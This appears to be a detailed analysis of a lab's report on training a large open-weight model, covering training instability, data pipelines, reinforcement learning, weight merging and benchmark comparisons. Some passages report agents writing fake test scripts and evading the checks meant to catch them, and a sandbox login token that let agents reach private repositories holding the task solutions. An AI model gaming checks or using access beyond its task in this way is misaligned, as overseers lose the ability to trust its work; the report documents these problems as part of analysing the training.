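The worst stretch of training came near the end of phase 1, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 around step 199,555. A model that gave all 250,624 vocabulary entries the same probability would have a loss of ln(250,624), or about 12.4, so the flagship briefly did worse than random guessing.

The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and failed again. Of ten attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then restarted the run from step 196,000. It got past the steps where the earlier attempts had spiked, and so did four later attempts that started from step 199,500 on the new branch.

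More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. More than 40 restarts from step 200,500 failed to get past the last spike, but rolling back to step 200,000 worked.

If the replays used the same batches in the same order, as is normal when a run resumes from a checkpoint, bad data alone can't explain the failures. The deeper rollbacks would have reached the same batches with slightly different weights, and training got through them without failing. More likely, the saved weights were already fragile, so a restart from the same checkpoint was likely to fail again.

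IFM set no limit on restarts because engineers can recognize a suspect checkpoint from repeated failures at one step. But a limit of, say, five attempts would have alerted them much sooner. The repetition also inflates the count of erased spikes, since every failed replay adds to it. If most of the 40-odd restarts ended in a spike, this stretch produced about a quarter of the 184 erased spikes in phase 1.

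### Possible causes of the instability

Difficult batches may set off a spike, but their effect clearly depends on the model. Among the smaller models, the 7B and 32B trained on the same batches at every step, yet the 7B had four times as many accepted spikes. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B also shared their batches, and the 3.7B had more than seven times as many as the 36B-A4B.

A mixture-of-experts design isn't enough to cause instability either, since the 36B-A4B had the fewest accepted spikes of any model. However, unlike the flagship, it uses grouped normalization, which IFM says substantially improves stability. The comparison across models gives that claim only mixed support. The 7B was the least stable of the smaller models despite using four normalization groups, and the 0.9B needed only three rollbacks with ordinary normalization.

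IFM hypothesizes that K2-V2's falling learning rate suppressed later spikes, while a constant rate let them continue. The vast majority of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with between 43% and 67% in the K2 Horizon runs with a constant learning rate. If spikes were spread evenly, 40% would fall in that period. The 0.9B model fits this explanation. It is the only K2 Horizon model whose learning rate fell during pre-training, and 91% of its spikes came early.

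The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence comes from models that also differ in size and data. IFM reports no test that changes only the learning-rate schedule. A constant learning rate also can't explain why the flagship needed so many more rollbacks than the 3.7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models, which had constant learning rates too. Nor can it explain why the flagship's rollback rate fell by two thirds between phases.

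IFM also checked whether the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, could give early warning of a spike. A high norm was linked to a higher chance of a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when the high norm may already have been part of the spike. Readings from 11 to 100 steps before a spike gave no useful signal.

Apart from the spikes, the four models that share a corpus trained very predictably. When IFM divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves nearly coincided, which suggests that IFM scaled their settings consistently. The comparison excludes the flagship, so it doesn't show whether the flagship's settings were also scaled consistently.

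### Four stages of mid-training

| Stage | Sequence length | Restarts | Rollbacks | Accepted spikes | Loss, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32k | 15 | 2 | 2 | 0.81 to 0.65 |
| 2 | 128k | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.51 to 0.46 |
| 3 | 512k | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0.47 to 0.45 |
| 4 | 512k | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 to 0.41 |

IFM describes mid-training as more stable than pre-training. The failures were milder, but rollbacks were slightly more frequent than in phase 2. The longest rollback was 1,249 steps, and ten of the 12 spikes barely crossed the threshold. There were three rollbacks in 57,000 steps, or 5.3 per 100,000, compared with 4.6 in phase 2. The loss fell within every stage, but losses can't be compared between stages because the data and sequence lengths changed.

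As the sequences got longer, IFM raised the base of the rotary encoding. It doubled the pre-training value of 500,000 for the first stage, then used 10 million for the other three. A higher base makes the slower of each attention head's 32 pairs of numbers rotate even more slowly. A pair returns to the same angle after a full turn, so its angle alone doesn't distinguish a short distance from a much longer one. By the standard formula, only four of the 32 pairs would take more than 524,288 tokens to complete a turn at a base of 500,000, compared with nine at 10 million.

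### Scores after each stage

IFM tested the flagship after every mid-training stage and compared it with four open-weight models: GLM-5.1 and GLM-4.7 from Z.ai, MiniMax-M2.7, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The table includes the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the reasoning puzzles in BBH, and the short Python tasks in MBPP. IFEval measures how often a response follows every checkable instruction in a prompt.

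| Test | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 91.1 | 89.7 | 92.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.9 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 88.5 |
| BBH | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 92.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 87.9 | 81.6 |
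| MBPP | 85.8 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| IFEval (whole prompt) | 85.2 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

The flagship gained 14.2 points on GPQA Diamond between the end of stage 1 and the end of stage 4, but only 0.4 on MMLU. It evidently got better at reasoning through hard questions and following instructions, while its general knowledge hardly changed. At the end of mid-training, it ranked first of the five models on two mathematics tests, second on IFEval, last on MMLU and in the middle on most of the other tests in the table.

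The comparison is uneven because the four rivals had been through full post-training and the flagship had not. But the flagship's mid-training data already included conversations, instructions and worked reasoning, so it was far from an ordinary base model. IFM ran all the models in its own harness, which keeps the method consistent but may not suit every rival equally well. IFM offers the scores as reference points for how abilities develop and says they aren't directly comparable with those of outside models.

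IFM's other models at the same stage are a fairer comparison. The flagship beat the dense 32B by 1.2 to 3.2 points on five of the six tests and was level with it on BBH. By the six-operations rule, it used about half as much training computation, because the 32B uses more active parameters and trained on more tokens. But the flagship's much larger number of stored parameters brought only a small gain on these tests, perhaps because both models were already close to the maximum score on several of them.

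### Score drops without a change in loss

Some scores fell sharply between or within stages. MBPP dropped 4.4 points, or 22 of its 500 problems, from the end of stage 2 to the end of stage 3, and then rose 6.2 points. During stage 4, BBH and MBPP both dropped suddenly and recovered by the next checkpoint IFM tested. The training loss did not change noticeably at either drop.

In a more extreme case, the 3.7B model's MMLU-Pro score fell by about 28 points partway through its first mid-training stage, then regained them by the next test.

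A model is unlikely to forget that much and relearn it so quickly. A temporary change in how it formats or finishes its answers is more likely, although IFM doesn't identify a cause. A test score can depend on the few tokens that give the final answer, so a small shift in those tokens could sharply lower the score but barely affect the loss, which is averaged over all the tokens in the training text.

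This makes any single checkpoint score less reliable than it looks. The weak MBPP result after stage 3 may be another temporary dip, which a researcher comparing two of the released checkpoints could mistake for a lasting loss of ability. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints would reduce that risk. IFM didn't run these benchmarks during phase 1 and used a different test procedure in phase 2, so its published curves don't show how the scores changed over the whole run.

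### Long-context results

RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in long inputs. In the simplest tasks, the model must find a fact hidden in unrelated text. In harder ones, it must combine or track several pieces of information. IFM tested the flagship after the first three mid-training stages.

| Checkpoint | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (trained at 32k) | 98.37 | 97.62 | 97.19 | – | – | – |
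| Stage 2 (trained at 128k) | 98.24 | 97.61 | 97.32 | 97.21 | 95.22 | – |
| Stage 3 (trained at 512k) | 98.43 | 97.55 | 97.04 | 96.54 | 94.22 | 90.65 |

A score of 90.65 at 128k is good, and well above the 7B's 76.90 at the same point. Stage 3 slightly lowered the flagship's accuracy at medium lengths, including a one-point drop at 64k.

The tests stop at half the training length for the first two stages but at only a quarter for the third. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points between 32k and 64k and by 3.6 between 64k and 128k. If it lost another 3.6 points with each further doubling, it would be about 83.5 at 512k, and lower if the decline kept accelerating.

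IFM advertises a "native" context of 524,288 tokens in its model card, and the model did train on sequences of that length. But IFM found only about 380,000 documents of 128k to 512k tokens in its pre-training corpus. These contain 60 billion tokens in total, while stages 3 and 4 used 318 billion. The rest must have come from repeated documents, shorter texts packed together or long examples that IFM generated.

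For one generated set, IFM had a language model write and answer a question using a few short passages from a document, then gave the flagship the full document. This produced reliable answers without requiring the language model to read the whole document. But only about 120,000 of the 6.5 million examples were longer than 128k tokens.

The model card reports only one long-context score, 76.0 on AA-LCR, a reasoning test with inputs of around 100,000 tokens. Neither the card nor *K2-Horizon* includes an accuracy test at 512k tokens. The RULER results stop before stage 4, so the 128k score comes from an earlier checkpoint than the released model.

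## Training for agent work: generated tasks, reinforcement learning and merging

IFM began training the flagship on agent work in the first stage of mid-training. Developers commonly save agent data for post-training, but IFM hypothesizes that a model already trained on many kinds of behaviour is better prepared for it. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts and so cannot help if the model never succeeds. Agent sessions can also run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes them useful for lengthening the context window.

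*K2-Horizon* reports no run without the early agent data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. This is also true of nearly all the data pipelines, because IFM published no ablations (comparison runs that leave out one ingredient) for them. The evidence is better for reinforcement learning and merging, because IFM tested the model before and after those steps.

IFM's pipelines and the public datasets it collected provide 106 million documents and trajectories with 1.17 trillion tokens. That is about half as many tokens as the flagship processed in mid-training and fine-tuning together. Three quarters of the trajectories come from IFM's own pipelines, and these are the largest sets:

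| Data | Examples | Tokens | Generating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about long documents | 6.5M | 211B | Qwen3.5 |
| Pull requests with added reasoning | 14.6M | 181B | Qwen3.5 |
| Research conversations with a search tool | 1.8M | 116B | not stated |
| Coding tasks from pull requests | 2.3M | 70B | Qwen3.5 |
| Office tasks from public documents | 0.33M | 28B | Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
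| Office tasks from code repositories | 0.32M | 24B | Kimi K2.6 |

Language models wrote only part of these 630 billion tokens. Most of the text in the first set is the documents themselves, and all the code in the second set is real.

IFM did not check most of the agents' final answers. It thinks that even a failed attempt can teach a model to explore a repository, plan and recover from errors. It similarly assumed that unverified pre-training data would be useful. There is no published comparison with a filtered version in either case.

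### Coding tasks from GitHub pull requests

A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for a software project, with a description and any discussion. Pull requests are useful for generating tasks because each contains both a realistic task and a solution. IFM collected accepted pull requests that changed no more than 15 files.

Pull requests rarely include the developer's reasoning, so IFM used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B to write the missing reasoning for about 21 million of them. IFM placed this text between the real files and edits, which made the results read like coding sessions.

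IFM also turned pull requests into tasks for a coding agent. GPT-OSS-120B received the finished change and wrote a task that would lead to it, without mentioning the pull request. Qwen3.5 then attempted the task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contained the repository as it was before the change.

Because nobody verified these solutions, IFM tried to keep the tasks at a suitable difficulty. Each task came with one of five levels of help, ranging from a request of one to three sentences to a detailed plan that named the files and functions involved. About 65% of tasks with small changes got one of the two lowest levels, and 65% of those with large changes got one of the two highest.

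Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score for every attempt, so IFM built a separate set of coding environments with tests:

1. Rules and a judge model removed unsuitable pull requests, such as those that changed only documentation.
2. A model rewrote each remaining pull request as a specification, and a second pass removed details that gave away the solution.
3. An agent based on Qwen3.5 installed the software the project needed and wrote a script to run the tests.
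4. IFM accepted the environment only if the script failed on the original code and passed with the developer's solution.
5. Another agent attempted the task, and a judge model searched its trajectory for signs of a broken environment, such as a missing package.

Step 3 is the weak point because the same agent builds both the environment and its test script. In early runs, the agent often wrote a script that ran no real tests, such as one that only checked whether the solution's files existed. IFM added automatic checks for such patterns, but agents got around them, so IFM also had a model read each script and its output.

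About 64,000 environments passed validation, and IFM used the 38,000 it rated as high quality for reinforcement learning. This reinforcement learning was probably for the smaller models that had coding experts, since none of the flagship's five experts specialized in agentic coding. The flagship more likely learned from these tasks during fine-tuning, because IFM also used them to collect trajectories from other models.

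### Mistakes that reached the model

IFM varied the wording, style and difficulty of its coding tasks, but not the sandbox. The repository was in /workspace in all 2.3 million trajectories, so the model learned to look for it there. When a test put the repository elsewhere, the model kept looking for /workspace. On tasks that did not name the folder, it used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%.

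From the fourth stage of mid-training, IFM used data with varied folders and an added step in which the agent checks which folder it is in. IFM does not report how much of the lost performance this recovered. The mistake is some of the best evidence that IFM is right to emphasize variety, because keeping one detail constant measurably hurt performance.

The first mid-training runs also produced a model that often called nonexistent tools. IFM found that some trajectories included calls to tools that the conversation had never declared, or used the wrong names for tools. It now runs every conversation through a program that checks each tool call against the tool's definition and rejects endless loops.

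Some loops were hard to detect. One agent whose terminal had frozen repeated the same action 819 times but wrote new reasoning each time, so every turn looked normal. IFM caught it by checking whether the terminal's output changed.

### Office tasks built from real files

Both of IFM's office pipelines start from real files. For the first, IFM searched the web for organizations in 18 economic sectors that were likely to publish working documents, such as a trucking association with tables of freight rates. It scored the files it found and kept about 115,000, more than half of them PDFs.

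To create a task, a program picks some files (or none) and a plan that sets the type of document to produce, the kind of work and the difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then writes a request in the form of an internal memo. Several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, carry out the work, and sometimes a model plays the user and asks for revisions.

The second pipeline uses 1.3 million office files from the code repositories in IFM's pull-request collection. Only about a quarter of the files it classified suited any of its 57 templates for office work, and these yielded 170,520 tasks. An agent based on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, suggests ways to vary the tasks based on a file. A separate program picks among the suggestions at random so that the agent doesn't keep choosing the same ones. A second agent turns the selection into an e-mail from a manager and, for a third of the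 tasks, writes additional files.

GDPval, a benchmark of professional office work, inspired both pipelines. The first covers all of GDPval's occupations, and some of its trajectories use the harness from Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark. IFM also modelled one set of long-document questions on Artificial Analysis's long-context test and used the prompt from its factual-knowledge test to generate abstention data. These choices make the flagship's scores on these tests weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar work, although they don't put test questions in the training data.

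### Tool use in generated databases

IFM's pipeline generates tool-use tasks from just the name of a subject, such as flight booking. A model designs a database for that subject, fills it with records and writes functions that an agent can call to read or change them. The agent sees the functions but not the database.

The pipeline then maps which functions depend on others. In a flight-booking database, for instance, a search might return the flight number that a booking function needs. Each task is a path through this map, so it requires only functions that exist. The pipeline sets up the database records so that the path works and adds misleading records. A model then writes the request and a program that checks the result.

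Every task must pass three tests: the reference solution runs, the checking program accepts the resulting database, and it rejects the original database. The last test catches a checking program that would give full marks to an agent that did nothing. IFM then has a model attempt each task several times and discards the tasks the model never solves. *K2-Horizon* does not give the number of tasks this pipeline produced.

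In a separate set of workplace tasks, a language model simulates every tool by reading its documentation and making up plausible results. This avoids unreliable online services, but the agent learns from responses that may differ from a real tool's.

### Search and science tasks

For search training, IFM linked Wikipedia articles into chains and wrote questions that require following a chain. To select questions that require searching and that an agent can answer, it kept only those that a strong model failed in all eight attempts from memory and that an agent with a search tool answered correctly in at least one of eight attempts.

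The science data comes from many smaller pipelines. The best documented one produced 9,220 tasks from research papers and question-and-answer sites, each with a program to check the answer. IFM found that tasks no agent could solve were often broken. Usually the reference solution and the checking program contained the same mistake, so the program rejected correct answers.

Another pipeline simulates a research community in which Kimi K3 plays ten scientists who share code, compete to publish first and pay each other for help. It supplied only 0.73 billion tokens.

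### Teacher models and the advisor

The models that generate trajectories are called teachers. Qwen3.5 wrote most of the coding data for mid-training. For fine-tuning, IFM mainly used two newer models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. IFM reports that they improved the flagship but gives no scores to show by how much.

A model that only imitates a teacher is unlikely to surpass it, so IFM looked for ways to create trajectories that the teacher could not produce in one attempt. In one method, the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, works through a series of pull requests from the same repository, starting each with a fresh context and a short summary of the earlier work. IFM then removes the summaries and joins the sessions into one long trajectory with 3 to 27 requests.

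For the hardest tasks, IFM added an advisor, a second model that can see the reference solution and the hidden tests. The agent doing the task, called the solver, can't see either. The process has four steps:

1. The solver drafts its next action.
2. If the draft would submit the work, the advisor reviews it. The advisor can also review drafts at regular intervals.
3. The advisor accepts the draft or writes a hint about what to check. The hint may refer only to evidence the solver can already see.
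4. If there is a hint, the solver writes a new response. IFM keeps that response and deletes the rejected draft.

Where the solver's software allows it, the hint becomes the start of the solver's own reasoning, written in the first person. In the resulting trajectory, the solver appears to notice its own mistake, although the hint came from a model that already had the answer. Training on such trajectories is meant to teach a model to check its work.

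IFM tried this on 168,990 tasks. The solver alone succeeded on 91,466 of them, or 54%. IFM reran the failures with the advisor, which added 31,954 successes and raised the success rate to 73%. The gain was largest on a set of terminal tasks, where the rate rose from 30.5% to 66.9%.

But the reruns also gave the solver a second chance, and some would have succeeded without an advisor. IFM did not report reruns without an advisor, so the 19-point gain is an upper limit on the advisor's contribution. IFM presents the figures only as the share of tasks that yield a successful trajectory.

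### The reinforcement-learning algorithm

IFM used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If the model makes G attempts and attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If one attempt out of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 1.73, and the others each have −0.58. If all the attempts get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so IFM discards the group.

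Training then minimizes this loss:

loss = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ log π(oᵢₜ)

Here oᵢₜ is a token that the model wrote in attempt i, nᵢ is the number of such tokens, and π(oᵢₜ) is the probability the current model assigns to that token given everything before it. Lowering the loss makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more likely and those of worse attempts less likely. Dividing by nᵢ gives every attempt equal weight, whatever its length. The sum leaves out text from tools and simulated users, since the model did not write it.

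The factor ρ corrects for a delay. Agent tasks vary greatly in length, and waiting for the slowest attempt would leave many chips idle. IFM therefore kept generating attempts while the model was being updated, so an older version of the model may have written some of the tokens. The correction is:

ρᵢₜ = min( π(oᵢₜ) / π_old(oᵢₜ), 2 )

If the current model gives a token a 30% probability and the older version gave it 20%, the token gets a weight of 1.5. Weights are capped at 2 so that a few tokens can't dominate an update. IFM discarded attempts containing any token from a model more than five updates old.

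If a sandbox crashed, IFM dropped the whole group of attempts instead of scoring the crashed one as zero, because the crash wasn't the model's fault. At first, a login token placed in the sandboxes gave agents access to IFM's private repositories, where they could find solutions to the tasks. IFM doesn't say which runs this affected.

### What the five experts learned

IFM trained five separate experts from the final mid-training checkpoint instead of one model on everything. This let different teams work independently and avoided the risk that fast progress in one domain would harm another. IFM did not test the single-model approach.

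| Expert | Training tasks | Source of the reward | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Generated and public search questions | Judge model compares the answer with a reference | 32 |
| Knowledge work | 5,600 office tasks | Judge model inspects the finished files | 32 |
| Tool use | Tasks with live databases, some with a simulated user | Program checks the final state, judge model checks the rest | 128 |
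| Scientific reasoning | 7,500 hard problems, mainly in mathematics, science and coding | Rules or a judge model | 16 |
| Instruction following and abstention | 15,000 prompts | Rules or a judge model | 8 |

The knowledge-work expert improved most on its own training tasks, with its average reward rising from 69.3% to 80.3%. With IFM's penalty for faulty tool calls included, the reward rose about twice as much, from 58.9% to 80.2%. About half of this larger gain came from avoiding penalties, as the share of attempts containing a faulty call fell from 32% to 0.1% during training.

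Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at tasks it already solves sometimes, or let it solve new ones. The knowledge-work expert shows signs of both. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of tasks it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%.

The tool-use expert's reward rose from 47.3% to 53.0%. The mid-trained model already used the tool-call format properly, so training had few faulty calls to correct.

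The search expert's result is less convincing. Its reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but that average excludes attempts that ran out of context. The share of such attempts grew from 14% to 22%, and if they count as zero, the reward rises only from 47.6% to 47.9%. About 84% of a typical search trajectory is text returned by the tools, so the 96,000-token limit was probably too low for this kind of work.

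For questions the abstention data marks as answerable, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining to answer 0.25. For unanswerable questions, declining earned 1 and any answer earned 0. IFM used equal numbers of the two kinds. These rewards strongly favour caution. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would average 0.625 by always declining, while one that always answered would average at most 0.5, even if it knew every fact.

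In its own abstention data, IFM marked a question for abstention if the answer varies with the source or the date, as a product's calorie count does. Because these labels don't depend on what the model knows, they teach it to recognize risky kinds of questions, which is useful but different from knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

### Merging the experts with ISO-RAM

IFM combined the experts by merging their weights, which takes a few minutes and needs no further training. Averaging the five sets of weights keeps only a fifth of a change that a single expert made to a parameter. Adding the changes together exaggerates anything several experts learned in common. ISO-RAM uses a different method for each kind of parameter.

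**RAM** merges the routed experts (small sub-networks inside each layer), the router and most other parts of the model. For each parameter, it averages the changes from only those of the five trained models that changed it by more than 0.00001. If one model raised a parameter by 0.01 and the other four did not change it, the merged model keeps the full 0.01 increase.

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) introduced RAM and compared it with older merging techniques on several kinds of agents. Two of the older methods, Fisher and Task Arithmetic, lost a lot of accuracy on memory tasks with long inputs. RAM+, a version that also rescales the changes, got the best results there. IFM used RAM without the rescaling.

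**ISO-Merger** handles the attention matrices and the shared experts. Every token passes through these parts, so all five trained models changed them. They hold only about 2% of the flagship's stored parameters but nearly a third of those active for each token. The method splits a matrix into three:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the input, those of U are directions in the output, and the singular values in Σ set how strongly each input direction affects its output direction. ISO-Merger keeps the original model's singular values Σ₀ and combines only the changes in direction:

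W_merged = U_merged Σ₀ V_mergedᵀ

U_merged = polar( U₀ + Σᵢ cᵢ ΔUᵢ )

In the second formula, Σᵢ sums over the five models, ΔUᵢ is model i's change in direction, and "polar" adjusts the result to keep the directions at right angles. V_merged has the same form. The coefficients cᵢ prevent double counting. If two models made the same change, each would get a coefficient of about one half, and if their changes did not overlap, each would get 1.

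*ISO* (2026), which introduced the method, supports keeping the singular values with an experiment. It replaced a fine-tuned model's singular values, in varying proportions, with those from a version trained by reinforcement learning. The model's performance hardly changed, which suggests that reinforcement learning works mainly through the directions.

IFM checked this on its own models. Rebuilding each trained model's matrices with the original singular values lost a median of only 1.4% of the change. The directions had also moved by a median of only 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the model, so adding the changes together is a reasonable approximation.

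### How much of each gain survived

IFM tested the model before reinforcement learning, the relevant expert and the merged model:

| Benchmark | Expert | Before | Expert's score | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | Search | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| GDPval (office work) | Knowledge work | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | Tool use | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
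| Humanity's Last Exam | Scientific reasoning | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | Instruction following | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Instruction following | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Instruction following | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | none | 37.8 | – | 46.1 |

The merged model kept about 65% of the expert's gain on τ³-Banking and 89% on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other tests for which IFM trained an expert, it scored higher than the expert. It also gained 8.3 points on Terminal-Bench, which had no expert.

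IFM takes this as a sign that skills transferred between domains, which may be right. The search expert, for example, could have benefited from the tool-use expert's training. But IFM did not publish merges that leave out one expert, or the individual experts' scores on Terminal-Bench. One expert might already have reached 46 there, in which case merging only preserved the gain. Some of the differences are also small. On IFBench, the merged model's lead over the expert amounts to about 14 of the 300 prompts.

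The table is good evidence that merging works at this scale, but not that ISO-RAM is better than a simpler method, because IFM gives no scores for plain averaging or for RAM alone. The only variant IFM mentions also uses ISO-Merger for the routed experts, which brought no measurable gain.

### Fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens

IFM used the merged model's weaknesses to decide what to cover in fine-tuning. It first trained the model on 280 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, using both successful and failed trajectories. It then trained the model on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value. In this last phase, IFM repeated only trajectories it knew to be correct.

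Fine-tuning seems to have contributed more than reinforcement learning on several tests. From the merged model to the released one, scores rose by 24.1 points on Terminal-Bench, 14.5 on τ³-Banking and 12.0 on Humanity's Last Exam. Reinforcement learning and merging together had added less than 9 points on each of these. On BrowseComp, however, they added 8.9 points and fine-tuning added 4.7.

The smaller models' results suggest the same conclusion. IFM skipped reinforcement learning for the 32B and fine-tuned it straight after mid-training, yet it scores 62.6 on Terminal-Bench, well above the flagship's 46.1 before fine-tuning. IFM reports no ablation in which the flagship is fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, which would show whether the five experts were still worth training. It also doesn't compare the two-phase schedule with training on correct trajectories throughout.

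### Whether others can reproduce the recipe

MBZUAI said at launch that the release would let others "inspect, reproduce, and adapt" the models. Doing this for the agent training depends on models that IFM did not make, because IFM released pipelines instead of finished trajectories. Anyone who wants the trajectories has to run Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and the other teacher models again.

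The trajectories could in principle be regenerated, since IFM describes the models it used for generation as open. But a new run would produce different trajectories, because the models' output is partly random and some pipelines depend on live websites and search engines. IFM made about 5 million requests to one commercial search service to create tasks. It does not estimate the cost of running such large models over hundreds of billions of tokens.

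The published code is also incomplete. IFM's list of released pipelines covers pull requests, office files, long documents, the advisor and one of the science pipelines, but includes no repository for the generated databases or the abstention questions. Outside vendors supplied some of the scientific-reasoning tasks, and IFM drew other data from an internal collection of coding-agent sessions. A lab with enough computing power could therefore follow most of the method and train a similar model, but it could not recreate this one from the published materials.

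The teacher models also limit how far anyone can trace the flagship's behaviour. The K2 Team's scientific reason for publishing its training data was to make such tracing possible. If the flagship picked up a habit from Kimi K3, a researcher can see the habit in the regenerated trajectories but can't look up where Kimi K3 learned it.

IFM found such habits in its own synthetic data. In one snapshot, 9.2% of examples referred to a "desired oververbosity" level, although no instruction had mentioned one. Many of the teachers also called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. These examples suggest that the teachers were trained partly on text from closed models. IFM now rejects such examples, but a filter for names and stray instructions can't remove subtler influences.

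## The developer's benchmarks: agentic tasks and coding

IFM compared the released flagship with four open-weight and three closed models on eight agentic and four coding benchmarks. It concluded in *K2-Horizon* that the flagship was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most of them at the time of release. That is true among the models IFM chose for its launch table. But a much smaller open-weight model, which IFM compared with its 32B model instead, beats the flagship on all three agentic and coding benchmarks for which IFM gives the smaller model's scores.

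### How IFM made the comparison

Besides using the usual high reasoning effort, IFM set the temperature to 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities as they are, and top-p to 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. It recommends the same settings to users.

Four of the tests were part of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index: GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode. For these, IFM followed version 4.1.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 6 August. IFM took rival models' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could, so 28 of the 75 rival scores below should come from there and 42 from IFM's own harness. The other five are for BrowseComp, where each rival model ran in the harness described in its developer's report or launch post.

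IFM blocked internet access in two coding tests, SWE-Atlas-QnA and SWE-bench Pro, and calls this "strict" mode. In Apex-Agents and WildClawBench, IFM used only English tasks without images. Nine cells in the table are empty, and IFM doesn't explain why. The September model card and the November report give the same scores for every result in the table.

| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM 5.2 | MiniMax-M3 | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT 5.6 Terra | GPT 5.6 Luna | Flagship's open-weight rank |
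|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,380 | 1,234 | 1,162 | 1,584 | 1,503 | 1,569 | 2 of 5 |
| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 37.3 | 28.7 | 31.1 | 2 of 5 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 71.6 | 64.8 | 67.5 | 1 of 5 |
| AutomationBench | 25.3 | 26.2 | 20.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 34.7 | 28.0 | 33.5 | 2 of 5 |
| Apex-Agents | 24.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 19.0 | 9.0 | 31.7 | 25.4 | 28.6 | 2 of 5 |
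| MCPMark | 67.7 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 66.9 | 2 of 5 |
| BrowseComp | 72.8 | – | 83.5 | 77.1 | 44.4 | 84.7 | – | 83.3 | 3 of 4 |
| WildClawBench | 50.9 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 52.3 | 34.2 | – | 60.0 | 50.4 | 4 of 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 | 80.5 | 75.7 | 80.9 | 2 of 5 |
| SciCode | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 39.9 | 53.6 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 4 of 5 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (strict) | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 25.5 | – | – | – | – | 1 of 4 |
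| SWE-bench Pro (strict) | 42.6 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 38.7 | – | – | 48.8 | 4 of 5 |

### Office work and what an Elo gap means

GDPval-AA consists of 220 professional tasks. The model gets a request, often with reference files, and has up to 250 turns to produce finished documents. It can search the web and run code. There is no answer key. Instead, judge models from several companies compare two models' submissions for the same task without knowing which model wrote which. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate, with ties counting as half a win:

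win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

GLM 5.2 is 57 points ahead of the flagship, so the judges should prefer its work about 58% of the time. GPT 5.6 Luna leads the flagship by 128 points and Claude Sonnet 5 leads it by 143, so the judges should prefer their work 68% and 69% of the time. The flagship is 61 points ahead of MiniMax-M3 and should win 59% of their comparisons. The three leads over the flagship are modest, since the judges should still prefer its work to Sonnet 5's on almost a third of tasks.

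Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 in this version of the test, so the flagship's rating of 1,441 implies that the judges, which are language models, would prefer its work to a human professional's 93% of the time. Human clients may have different preferences.

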